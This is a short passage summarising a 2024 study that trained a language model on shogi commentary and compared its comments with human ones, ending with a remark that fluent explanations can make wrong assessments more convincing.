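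Other researchers want to put the assessment into words. In *将棋解説文の構成要素を考慮した解説文生成手法の検討* ("A method for generating shogi commentary that considers its components"), 佐々木 and 関 (2024) argue that the evaluations and move sequences on shogi broadcasts entertain viewers but are inadequate as commentary. They trained a language model on about 700,000 comments linked to positions and moves. In their evaluation, its comments matched human ones on several components of commentary, which include planned moves, formations and who is ahead. If a comment says that a player's king is exposed, viewers can check this on the board, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong assessment more convincing.
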